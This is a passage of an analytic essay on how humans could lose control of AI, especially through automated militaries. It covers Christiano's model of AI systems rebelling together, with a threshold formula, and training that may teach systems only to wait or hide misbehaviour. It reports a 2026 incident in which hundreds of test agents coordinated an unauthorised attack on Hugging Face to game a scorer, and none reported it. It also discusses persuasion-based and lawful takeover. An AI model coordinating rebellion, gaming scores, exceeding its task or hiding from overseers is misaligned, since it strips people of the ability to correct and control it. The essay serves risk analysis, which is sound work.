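In an inert failure, such as a laptop crash, the machine does nothing. In a hostile failure, it keeps using force against people it should protect or obey, although it has no aim of rebelling. The American Patriot air defence system has failed in both ways. In February 1991, a small timing error in a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia had grown over about 100 hours of continuous use, so the battery looked for an incoming Iraqi missile in the wrong part of the sky and never fired. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. In March 2003, another Patriot battery classified a returning British jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

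The inert failure killed more people, so a system that fails by doing nothing can still be dangerous. But engineers could safely approach the battery that had not fired and install new software, which arrived the day after the attack. A weapon that mistakes friends for enemies might also fire on the engineers.

Automated systems can obstruct their own repair without using force. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. Engineers lost many of the internal tools they would normally have used to find the problem, and the buildings' security measures slowed those who went to fix it in person. The outage lasted about six hours.

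A similar fault could cause a deadlock if the guards are armed. Suppose that automated sentries around a military data centre fire at anyone without a valid digital pass, and the computer inside that issues the passes crashes. A technician would need a pass to go in and restart it, but it can't issue one until it is restarted, and the sentries, working as designed, would fire at her without one. People could solve this with an off switch outside the fence or soldiers able to destroy a few sentries. If the same fault had affected every base, they would need a switch or enough soldiers at each one, at a time when phones, fuel deliveries and hospitals might have failed too.

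Designers could try to make armed machines become inactive when they fail. Railway signals work this way, since a signal that loses power should stop the trains. A drone could land when it loses contact with its commander. But an enemy could then ground a whole fleet by jamming its radio, so an army at war has a strong reason to let drones continue without contact. The safest peacetime setting may therefore be unacceptable in war, when a shared shock is most likely.

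### Would the failure reach every army?

Rival armies buy from different suppliers, which should limit how many of them a single flaw affects. China largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage because few Chinese organisations used the software. If a flaw disabled every American military drone, China's drones would probably still fly. That would be a disaster for the United States, but people in general would not have lost control of armed force.

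The protection is weaker within alliances, where many countries fly the same aircraft and share the same networks. It may also be weaker than it looks between rivals if their models are trained on much the same public data, as the studies of correlated errors suggest. In a war, one army's failure could also cause the other's. If American drones behaved erratically, Chinese drones would have to respond to behavior that was not part of their training, and their response could cause more errors in the American drones. This could happen even if the two armies had no supplier in common, though presumably only while they were close enough to fight.

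Even a worldwide breakdown would probably return coercive power to people. When Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, clan militias took over much of the country. If every automated army stopped working, people with rifles would probably take over in the same way, though they might be terrible rulers and many people might die.

Hostile failures could keep people from taking over for a while. But drones need charged batteries, ammunition and spare parts, and a failure broad enough to paralyse society would probably stop these supplies too. A narrower failure might corrupt only the way drones choose their targets and leave the supplies running, but then people would still have working communications and transport, which they could use to cut off the drones' supplies. Malfunction alone could therefore cause a permanent loss of control only if the weapons failed while everything that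 sustains them kept working, and people were unable to interrupt that support.

That combination seems unlikely to arise by accident and last for years. Christiano's cascade doesn't depend on it, because some of the machines in it deliberately stop obeying.

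## Why would armed systems turn against their operators at the same time?

*What failure looks like* does not explain how a system that ignores an order could count on the others to do the same. Four years later, Christiano (2023) offered an answer in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers.

### Two stable outcomes

As in Christiano's earlier stories, AI systems run much of the economy, would fight any war and do most of the work of catching other AI systems that misbehave. He doesn't think this is bad in itself. Even in the futures he is optimistic about, AI systems could eventually overpower humanity if they all acted together, but they don't want to. He thought people would probably have been OK if every deep-learning system had turned on them at the time of the talk.

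The systems might want to take over for either of the reasons in his earlier stories: to control whatever records their scores, or to pursue another goal they had hidden during training. He considered both plausible and gave his conclusions a probability of "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely.

Suppose that many systems have such a motive. As long as a takeover is impossible, they all behave well, because the others would stop a lone rebel or report it to people. Once they could win by acting together, two outcomes are stable. Either they all obey, because each expects the others to stop it if it rebels, or they all rebel, because each expects the others to join. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup.

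A war could lead armed systems that had been obedient to rebel together, because people would find it harder to notice and correct problems. A few visible defections could also start a rebellion, as other systems see the strange behavior, conclude that people are losing control and join in, which makes the loss of control more likely. Systems might also tell one another when to rebel. The easier a takeover would be, the fewer defections it would take to start a wider rebellion.

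If Christiano is right, the same machines could obey for ten years and then all rebel in one afternoon, without any change in their goals. Their past obedience would mostly be evidence of how they expected one another to act.

### When would a system join?

A simple formula captures the main idea. Let p be a system's estimate of the chance that a rebellion succeeds. Let G be what it gains if it joins a successful rebellion, and L what it loses if it joins a failed one, both compared with continuing to obey. On average, joining gains it pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

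p > L / (G + L)

If a system would lose nine times as much from a failed revolt as it would gain from a successful one, it joins only if it estimates the chance of success at more than 90 per cent. If it would gain nine times as much as it would lose, the chance only has to be above 10 per cent.

Two outcomes are stable because p, the chance that a rebellion succeeds, depends on what the other systems do. Suppose an army has 1,000 automated brigades and a rebellion succeeds only if at least 600 take part. A brigade that expects to rebel alone puts p at 0, so it obeys even if it would lose very little by failing. If it expects all the others to rebel, it puts p at 1 and joins even if failure would be terrible. A war that tied down the loyal brigades might reduce the number needed from 600 to 300, so each brigade would need less confidence in the others before it joined.

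The formula applies only if a system that stays out gets nothing from a rebellion that succeeds without it. If it would get some benefit B anyway, the threshold becomes L / (G − B + L). If G and L are equal, for example, the threshold is 50 per cent when B is zero. It rises to 67 per cent if a bystander would get half of what a rebel gets, because the system can then benefit while others take the risk. But if the winners would punish bystanders as severely as people punish failed rebels, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. A brigade might therefore join a rebellion it did not want to start, to avoid being punished if the rebels won.

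### Why punishing small failures may not help

People can punish a system only if its rebellion fails, so punishment affects its decision only through L, the outcome of a failed rebellion. A large enough penalty can raise the threshold for rebelling from a 90 per cent chance of success to 99 per cent, but never to 100. No penalty can therefore deter a system that is certain of winning.

Training might work better than punishment because it can change a system's goals, but Christiano worries that it might not. In his example, an AI system disables the server it runs on, and people then give this behaviour a low score in training. The system might learn not to do such things, or it might learn that if it does them, it must make sure no human can ever give the low score. Either lesson would have avoided the low score, and Christiano finds it very unclear which one training would teach.

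An audience member asked whether AI systems might take over a single country, such as North Korea, first. Christiano answered that this depends on what the systems want. If a system wants even 30 seconds of control over its own computer, he said, people will see many small, strange failures, which would be excellent evidence of the danger. But if developers train against each failure, the remaining systems may learn to misbehave only on a larger scale. He hoped that if AI systems did take over a country, people would not treat it as just another training example.

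This argument goes further than his 2019 essay, which argued that small failures might not alarm people enough. In this version, repairs remove the impatient systems, whose mistakes would have served as warnings, and leave the patient ones.

A repair that removed a system's desire for control would reduce G to zero and leave the system no reason to join a rebellion, but one that only taught it to wait would leave G unchanged. The two systems would behave differently only when a takeover looked possible to them, and nobody can safely test for that by giving an army of drones a real opportunity. Developers can simulate one, but a system that had learned to wait would behave well if it recognised the simulation. Christiano was somewhat optimistic that, if the danger is real, researchers would get fairly compelling demonstrations of it in the laboratory, but he was less sure that people would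 act on them.

### How one machine can make the difference

In "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a crowd's behaviour can depend on one person. He imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person has a threshold of 0, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window without waiting for anyone else, the second joins him, the two of them bring in the third, and soon all 100 are rioting.

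If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends after the first person breaks a window, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but a newspaper would report a lone vandal instead of a mob.

If automated brigades behaved like this, a general would learn very little from a failed rebellion. Suppose one brigade rebelled and the other 99 stayed loyal. Those 99 may be nowhere near rebelling, or a single software update to one of them might be enough to make the whole army rebel.

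Granovetter's thresholds are numbers of people, while the threshold in the formula is a probability. They are related because each visible defection makes success look more likely. In peacetime, a brigade that requires a 25 per cent chance of success might join a rebellion after 200 others have, but in the middle of a war it might join after only 20.

The people in Granovetter's crowd have different thresholds, but an army might run on many copies of one AI model. Suppose each of its 100 brigades will rebel only once 30 others have. If 29 malfunction in a way that looks like rebellion, the other 71 still obey, but if one more malfunctions, the remaining 70 all join at once. Identical machines would therefore withstand small disturbances better than Granovetter's crowd, but a large enough disturbance would leave no loyal brigades.

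This complicates the case for buying from several suppliers. Using several makes a shared flaw less likely to disable every brigade, but it may also bring in a few brigades with low thresholds, whose defection sets off the others. However, early defections would warn people, and a chain reaction stops wherever there is a gap in the thresholds. An army couldn't tell which arrangement was safer without knowing the thresholds, and there is no established way to measure them.

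Copies may also be able to rebel together without waiting to see who goes first. Because they have had the same training, each can predict that the others would probably draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Two strangers who have to meet in New York, for example, might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. A declaration of war could serve the same purpose for machines, since a copy that took the news as a sign that it was time to rebel could infer that the others had too.

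But copies of a model rarely have the same evidence. A drone above the capital may have live footage of an army in chaos, while another in a hangar has only day-old information. Neither can be sure what information the other has, or whether engineers retrained the other last month, and a drone that wrongly predicts the others will join it rebels alone. People can also use the similarity between copies, because a test that catches one copy misbehaving is evidence about all of them.

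### What coups have in common with this

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups are coordination problems. He thinks most officers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers, so they join whichever side they expect everyone else to join. Two common views instead treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as something like an election, in which officers support the side they prefer. Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana.

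The plotters therefore have to make their victory look inevitable. They seize a broadcasting station and announce that they are in control, often before this is true, and if enough officers believe them, it becomes true. Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they can more easily influence what other officers expect by calling meetings and sending orders through the normal chain of command.

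The plotters of the 1991 Moscow coup were very senior, but they did a poor job of convincing officers that it would succeed. At their televised press conference, the hands of the acting president, Gennady Yanayev, trembled, and that evening the state news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank.

A government can also use television to stop a coup. In February 1981, Spanish rebels held the parliament in Madrid at gunpoint, and a general sent tanks into Valencia. Nearly seven hours after the attack on parliament, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered commanders to defend the constitution. The rebellion collapsed the next day.

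For automated brigades, the network that carries reports of what each one is doing would play the role of the television station. A system that controlled this network could start a rebellion by falsely reporting that one had begun. People could also use the network to show wavering brigades that the rest were loyal. But brigades that exchange messages in milliseconds might all choose a side long before a human leader could address them.

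People might gain an advantage before a rebellion starts by sending the brigades fake invitations to rebel, then retraining or scrapping any that accept. If the brigades knew about this, they would have to treat a genuine invitation as a possible trap, which would lower p. The danger, which Christiano also describes for other small failures, is that the brigades that pass these tests may just be good at recognising traps rather than loyal.

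### Would the most powerful systems keep the others in line?

Richard Ngo raised a different objection in the comments on the 2019 essay. He argued that the influence-seeking systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so he expected them to police one another and strengthen the safeguards against it. As an analogy, he suggested that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this is unlikely because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate or to commit to what happens afterwards.

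In the formula, a system that does well under human rule has a large L and perhaps a small G. For example, an AI system that already manages half of an army's budget would risk a great deal to gain the other half.

Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might still be a faster or more certain way to gain influence. The systems might expect people to organise and take back the influence they had lost. They might also expect to seize human resources in the confusion, or to be given more power by people desperate for help. If people are going to take away a system's influence anyway, it has little to lose by rebelling. By the same reasoning, a defence ministry that announced when it would scrap a drone fleet would lower the fleet's threshold for rebelling.

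Wei Dai also thought that such a failure could happen without strong coordination, and gave the example of China's Warlord Era, when many commanders became warlords at around the same time. After President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, the government in Beijing was too weak to discipline its generals. They kept their troops, taxed the provinces they held and fought one another for more than a decade. They didn't need a common plan to do this, because each general needed only to believe that nobody could punish him for ignoring Beijing.

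The example is good evidence that an army can stop obeying its government without a conspiracy, but weaker evidence that people in general could lose control this way. The warlords' soldiers were human, and the Nationalists defeated or bought off enough warlords to reunify the country, at least formally, in 1928. If AI systems fought one another, people might similarly be able to ally with one side, though a war between automated armies could kill a great many people first.

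Ngo answered that everything depends on whether a group of systems could coordinate to cause a catastrophe and profit from it while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Wei Dai asked whether Ngo didn't expect AI systems to reach that point eventually if alignment remained unsolved. The main alternative Wei Dai could see was that the systems would have no reason to cause disruption because they expected to end up with nearly everything anyway. He considered this almost as bad.

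Ngo said that he was mostly questioning whether things would go badly in this particular way. He thought the systems probably would reach that point but was pretty uncertain. It would depend partly on whether attack was easier than defence, how many powerful systems were aligned, how willing the others were to take risks and how they governed themselves. Ngo's argument gives some reason to expect a long peace between powerful AI systems, but systems that protect an arrangement because they benefit from it may not protect the part that keeps people in charge.

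### Seven hundred agents in July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in a joint attack that their operator had not ordered. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

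About 500 of the agents that exchanged messages did not join the attack. The investigators don't say that these agents refused, and some may not have been running at the time. They looked separately at 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, and over 90 per cent joined. They describe one agent that decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

The agents apparently wanted to cheat on the test by tricking the program that would score them, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way, and many of the agents had such a target. The agents believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI hadn't set up this check. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an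 interest in the scoring program, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or something similar. These counts are uncertain because an AI model produced them and the investigators had no time to check them in detail.

OpenAI's technical report likewise calls the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. Its shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. OpenAI does not suggest in either account that the agents were trying to free themselves from human control.

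Participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that part of the attack worked. This resembles the cascade in Christiano's talk, but systems in his cascade join because joining is safer when many others do, while these agents may have joined mainly because the attack now looked useful. At least one agent was also influenced by what the others were doing. It noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

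Many of the agents also thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose and L was close to zero. One that agreed to end its run early, to gather information for the rest, reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". Others took risks because they wanted to help the group, which the formula leaves out if G and L count only a system's own gains and losses. An army could therefore underestimate the risk of rebellion if it considered only what each machine stood to gain for itself.

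The agents did police one another, though not on OpenAI's behalf. One asked the group for permission to email a researcher about access to some data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it. In Christiano's talk, a lone rebel is in danger partly because other systems will report it. Here, hundreds of agents saw serious misconduct, but Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting humans, and none in which an agent did so. Some thought that reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, so agents with clear instructions and someone to contact might have behaved differently.

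About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. This fits the idea that copies can easily act together. But the agents also had similar tasks, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that some training had taught agents to collaborate. Nobody ran the same test with a mixture of unrelated models, so it is unclear how much it mattered that most of the agents were copies. The cooperation was not always smooth, and agents sometimes overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

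OpenAI had already had a chance to stop agents from communicating this way. In early July, agents overloaded a shared service that they were also using to exchange messages. OpenAI paused some tests and replaced the service, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. If developers respond by training models not to do this again, they face the same uncertainty as Christiano about what the models will learn. The models might stop attacking other people's computers, or they might only stop discussing attacks where investigators can read the messages.

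The attack is much weaker evidence about armed forces. The agents had no weapons and had been told to break into software, though not Hugging Face's. None of them had to choose between obeying a commander and firing on her. Most risked only a failed test, while a brigade that rebels risks destruction. The agents also depended on computers that other people controlled. Most stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, apparently because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

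The attack does show that separate AI systems can find one another and organise within days, even when their operator believes it has kept them apart. A general who put her brigades on separate networks to stop them from conspiring would be relying on the same kind of barrier.

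## Could people lose control without force being used?

Machines that could persuade people to give up power, or buy it from them, would not need to organise a rebellion. After Shulman got Christiano to agree that robot armies matter to the 2019 story, Vanessa Kosoy asked why they did. Her comment under *What failure looks like* imagined a takeover by persuasion in which the physical elimination of people comes only as an "afterthought", once AI is already in control and has machines to do people's physical work. Killing everyone might not require an army, because people might all agree to voluntary euthanasia, possibly without understanding what it meant. Any fighting might be mostly between humans.

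People could also sell their power lawfully, or come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody tries to take control back. We can test whether any of these endings could happen without force by supposing that people still command a working army and later decide to resist.

### Persuasion

If persuasion works, that day never comes. The army is intact and loyal, but its commanders see no reason to use it.

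However, persuasion would have to keep working for as long as people had weapons. If AI advisers had a 95 per cent chance of winning over each new president, they would have only about a 36 per cent chance of winning over 20 in a row, and a single unconvinced president could send in the troops. Persuasion is more dangerous if it only has to last until machines replace the troops. Kosoy's AI has machines that can do people's physical work before it kills anyone, and such machines could presumably also guard a building.

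It is unclear how easily AI could manipulate people on this scale. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written before ChatGPT and based heavily on Shulman's ideas, argues that evolution should have left strangers without easy ways to manipulate people who don't trust them. But it also says that better AI-generated text and video could plausibly make even short encounters much more persuasive. The evolutionary argument is weaker still for an AI companion that someone has confided in every day for ten years, because that person no longer treats it as a stranger.

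Kulveit and colleagues point out that harmful ideologies have so far needed living believers to spread them. A belief that led all its followers to kill themselves would die out with them. If machines can spread ideas on their own, this limit no longer applies, and Kosoy's mass euthanasia scenario becomes a little easier to imagine.

Wei Dai suggested that people could lose control without any plot if AI-powered propaganda made everyone "effectively insane". They might still have an army, but they would be as likely to use it on one another as on the machines.

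### Buying power lawfully

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argued in 2025 that a peaceful transfer of power to AI would probably be good. In such a transfer, people would willingly hand over power through legal and economic processes. For example, AI systems might gain legal rights, trade with people and get hired to run society. Barnett objects to AI systems taking power by force but considers that unlikely. He also suspects that the transition to AI will be more peaceful than the transition to agriculture was.

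Barnett argues that legal rights for AI systems would make violence less likely. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he expects that some AI systems will have goals their makers didn't intend. If they can't pursue those goals lawfully, they have a reason to deceive people or escape. He keeps this argument separate from the question of whether AI systems can suffer, because people would benefit from granting the rights either way.

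Barnett refers to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article in which Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that, by default, people and AI systems would each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other did, even though the conflict would harm both. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small trades, and each would lose the benefit of future trades if it attacked.

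As a rough calculation, suppose an AI system at peace with people values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. An income that lasts for ever is then worth ten times its annual amount. The system does better to keep trading with people unless seizing their property would bring it, after its losses in the fight, more than ten times what it earns from them in a year. People are therefore safe if they are good customers and partners, or if they are hard to attack. Once AI does nearly all work better than people, they have less to offer as partners, and if AI systems also run the army, people are easy to attack.

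Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that people's property could be safe even then. In his view, property is secure when everyone respects the rules because they expect others to, and this doesn't depend on direct trade or the balance of hard power. He argues that AI systems that took the property of idle humans would weaken the rules that protect their own. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said AI systems would not kill or steal from people because doing so would undermine a system that is extremely valuable to them. An AI system that expects newer models to overtake it might also leave human property alone so that its own isn't taken next.

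A state can take one group's property without making other groups fear for theirs. In the nineteenth century, the United States took vast amounts of land from Native American nations while the law went on protecting settlers' property. The settlers did not conclude that their own farms would be next, because everyone could tell which group the rules protected. The Native American nations lost their land largely because they could not defeat the army. AI systems could similarly take humans' property while continuing to protect their own.

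People could also become destitute without any theft. In Kulveit's discussion, one participant asked what would happen if AI systems bought up farmland for other uses, and another imagined them owning all water rights. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if many people died as a result, but he expects so much wealth that providing for everyone will be easy. In his view, people could live on welfare, charity, help from relatives, dividends, sales of their assets, or jobs such as childcare, where customers may prefer a human. The first participant replied that people would no longer have the bargaining power to secure any of this.

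If an AI owned people's water under a valid contract, people with a working army could still take it back, because the AI would have nobody to enforce the contract. A lawful transfer is therefore permanent only if it includes the security forces. Governments could lawfully transfer those too, by hiring AI systems to run their armies and police, but the AI systems would then hold the power to use force.

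In a story Barnett told in 2023, the share of the economy produced by AI and robots rises from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within one to ten years. People retire and hand over "all the keys of power" but keep their titles. At first, nearly all the AI systems are happy to work for them. Then the systems' values drift, and they decide to stop listening. The outcome is the same as in Christiano's story of an ignored order, but here it comes about lawfully. In 2025, Barnett still called this his best guess for how things could go wrong. He gave it a probability of no more than 50 per cent, mainly because the machines wouldn't need to deceive anyone, so people could ask AI to predict the danger and help them avoid it.

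### Dependence

People can start to depend on AI before it does the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A student who expects AI to run the power grid in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to run it. If enough students think this way, people will need AI to run the grid because nobody will have learned how.

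A loyal army is least useful here, since shutting the machines down could starve the population, as in Critch's Production Web.

People can depend on a machine without having to obey it. Every modern country depends on its power stations, but they don't give anyone power over the government, because it can take over a station and keep the engineers working. People who depended on AI could similarly capture the systems and give them new instructions. They would lose control only if the systems refused to work for them, or if nobody knew how to change the instructions without breaking something vital.

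A 1974 strike in Northern Ireland shows how much such a refusal can achieve. Unionist workers who opposed a power-sharing government cut the electricity supply, and the army could not run the power stations, even with thousands of British soldiers there. The government collapsed after two weeks. Force played a part too, since paramilitaries enforced the strike with roadblocks and threats, but soldiers could clear roadblocks more easily than they could replace the power workers.

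People who depend on machines might be unable to take back control suddenly but still able to do so gradually. If retraining enough engineers takes ten years and food stocks last three months, a government would be foolish to shut the machines down tomorrow, but it could train the engineers while the machines kept working. To prevent the training, AI systems would have to persuade people that it was pointless, threaten to stop work at once, or use force against the schools. Competition might also prevent it even if the machines did nothing, because a country that paid for thousands of redundant engineers would be poorer than its rivals.

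### Force that nobody uses

A transfer of power can be almost bloodless and still depend on who has the weapons. In February 1948, the Communists took over Czechoslovakia by largely constitutional means. Twelve non-Communist ministers resigned in a dispute over Communist control of the police, expecting this to bring down the government. The Communists brought crowds and an armed workers' militia onto the streets, while the defence minister, who sympathised with them, kept the army in its barracks. President Edvard Beneš feared civil war and Soviet intervention, so he appointed the government the Communists wanted. He would have had a very different choice if the police and the army had been on his side.

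The Communists held force in reserve, and the threat worked because Beneš could see what would happen if he refused. Citizens can also threaten force. Kulveit and colleagues describe revolution as their last resort and argue that the threat of unrest makes governments listen even when nobody revolts. Security forces that used AI to predict unrest would remove this threat, perhaps without firing at anyone.

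Predicting a revolution may be harder than this suggests. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1989 that revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them. People hide their opposition until they see others show theirs, so nobody knows how many would join. An AI system that reads private messages might find some of the hidden opponents, but people who know their messages are being read will hide their views there too. Jedlička, who cites Kuran, concedes that a sufficiently advanced AI with enough data might predict upheavals and trigger them.

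Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the government predicting protests well, though. If a million people surprised the government by filling the capital, the government could still send machines that don't refuse orders. If everyone knew this, fewer people would come.

One participant in Kulveit's discussion thought the central problem was automating violence rather than work. He argued that the powerful had always needed ordinary people's labour, but treated them well only after firearms made mass armies worthwhile. A member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team replied that modern armies could already put down much larger unrest than they do, if they had the will, and that economic power and culture partly hold them back. But some of the reluctance is the soldiers' own, and a government that replaced them with machines would no longer have to overcome it.

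The threat of force can also make other kinds of pressure work. If AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income, the government can stop a protester's payments without sending anyone to her home. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such support would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. Stopping her payments would be hard to call violence, but the police would eventually come if she took food from a shop or stayed in her flat without paying rent.

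### Would people just watch?

Jedlička thinks that scenarios of gradual disempowerment reduce people to "relatively static onlookers". He expects AI to create opposing political groups. "AI-loyalists" would include workers and companies whose income depends on AI, and their opponents would include people who had lost their jobs or independence to it. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss this conflict and assume that AI-equipped security forces will stop any revolution.

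His main historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Both are good evidence that people resist technology that threatens their livelihoods, even at great risk.

The Luddite revolt and the Swing Riots are poor evidence that resistance succeeds. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. One soldier guarding a Yorkshire mill reportedly refused to fire because he might hit some of his brothers, and a court martial sentenced him to be flogged. Most of the other soldiers obeyed. After the Swing Riots, the authorities hanged 19 people and sent almost 500 to penal colonies in Australia.

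The Swing rioters did achieve something, however. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots Jedlička cites, found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. Some farmers had never much wanted them, and some magistrates had advised farmers to stop using them. The rioters benefited because the people meant to enforce the law against them partly took their side, whereas an automated police force might have protected every machine.

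Jedlička also mentions the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on the use of AI in scripts. But the writers had leverage because the studios still needed them, and in gradual loss-of-control stories people lose that kind of leverage first.

Jedlička writes that a revolt could fail, and that failure could strengthen the existing order, delay change for decades or permanently set a society's path. He also thinks that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolution suddenly interrupted them. He therefore disagrees with those scenarios mostly about how quiet the decline would be.

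His criticism applies less well to Christiano, who in *What failure looks like* expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will mostly be poorly aimed. People may sense that something is wrong without knowing which law or company to change. Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and organise against it, and answer that each part of society puts pressure on the others. If voters use the state to protect human jobs, for example, companies that profit from automation will spend their growing wealth on changing the laws and public opinion.

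Kulveit rejects the idea that technology alone decides the future. In 2025 he criticised Mechanize for this kind of determinism and argued that humanity could become better at acting together. He saw a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. Another participant replied that such a change in humanity might take 100 or 500 years, while the problem would arrive in 10 to 50.

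Resistance therefore has the best chance of success while governments still need human workers and troops. Jedlička gives a reason to expect people to react early. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI. Such an upheaval could come before the technology does and change how it develops. If he is right, the long, quiet build-up in the gradual stories may never happen.

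But early resistance could also speed up the automation of the police. In 1839, when the Chartists were campaigning for the vote and the government feared an uprising, Parliament allowed English counties to set up professional police forces. If a government faced riots over AI and wasn't sure its police would stop them, it would have a strong reason to buy machines to do it.

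## Is the military where control is really lost?

A government that bought machines to put down riots would be replacing the soldiers and police who might later have helped people regain control. Whether that makes the military the place where control is lost depends on whether we mean where the causes build up, where people last have a chance to reverse course, or where the final step happens.

The mistake that causes a plane crash, the moment the crash becomes unavoidable, and the crash itself can happen at different times and places. For example, a ground crew loads too little fuel, the pilots notice only after they have passed the last airport within reach, and the plane comes down in a field. An investigator who studied only the crash site would learn little about preventing the next crash.

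In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman described a takeover of this kind. It starts when companies and states that fear being overtaken accept weaker safeguards. People lose their last good chance to keep control inside the data centres. The tools for controlling an AI system, such as the program that retrains it after bad behaviour, are software, and a system that hacks the computers they run on can disable them. It can then send people reassuring reports while they build robots, factories and weapons that it will control. The last stage may come in the army, when the machines disobey an order.

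Shulman therefore thought the software was the critical thing to watch. This is consistent with his insistence in 2019 that Christiano say more about robot armies. When the army disobeys, people learn what kind of world they have ended up in, but by then they can't do anything about it.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* nearly reverses these answers. The military is one cause of the loss of control, because fear of falling behind China keeps people from shutting down factories they no longer understand. Their last chance to keep control is in those factories, and the final events happen mainly in sensors and data centres. Looking only at where the shooting starts would therefore miss most of the military's role in the story.

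### The case for the military

People who had lost their jobs and political influence might win them back if they still commanded the army. Without the army, even people who had kept their jobs and savings would have them only for as long as the machines allowed it. On this view, whoever commands superior force decides whether any other loss becomes permanent.

Shulman told Patel that the number of giant data centres is limited and that people can find them. AI systems that had secretly taken over their own servers would still be vulnerable to bombing until they controlled human society or had infrastructure that could survive without people.

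Armies also settle disputes that civilian institutions can't. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Shulman said that in Latin America the president and congress often take opposite sides, the supreme court may be divided, and the military ends up choosing between them. In April 1992, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, dissolved Congress. Its members swore in his vice-president to replace him, but the army backed Fujimori, and he stayed in office until 2000. If the army were made up of machines, they would decide such disputes.

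Losing the army might also make it impossible for people to regain control. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted a far better armed opponent. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in either war, but couldn't easily suppress scattered fighters within the ethical, legal and reputational limits they faced. He thought AI would be overwhelmingly good at suppressing an insurgency, because it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones, and use satellites to find people who had thrown their phones away. His argument assumes that AI already rules the territory and is willing to kill, so it is a reason to think that losing an army would be permanent, but not that it will happen.

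O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the risks may be especially serious when AI agents have state power, because they may follow unlawful orders more willingly than human employees do. This concern covers the whole government. An obedient AI prosecutor could jail a president's opponents without any soldier's help. Daniel Kokotajlo, in Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his views, expects a handful of superintelligent systems to control both "the robot armies" and the information people see, so the military is only part of what he fears.

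### The case against

Armies get their weapons from industry. In early 1942, American car makers switched from civilian cars to war production, and Ford's new plant at Willow Run in Michigan eventually finished about one bomber an hour. Shulman told Patel that even if nobody built a formal military, AI could control a robotic industrial base because it would be operating all of it.

Civilian robots could far outnumber soldiers. Shulman has imagined a world with thousands or millions of robots per person. A country of 300 million people with 1,000 robots each would have 300 billion robots. If AI could turn one in 10,000 of them into a usable weapon, it would have 30 million, more than 20 for every person now on active duty in the American armed forces. Most of the robots would be slow, unarmoured and in need of charging, so soldiers might beat them by cutting the power. Still, keeping robots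 out of the army would not be enough to make people safe.

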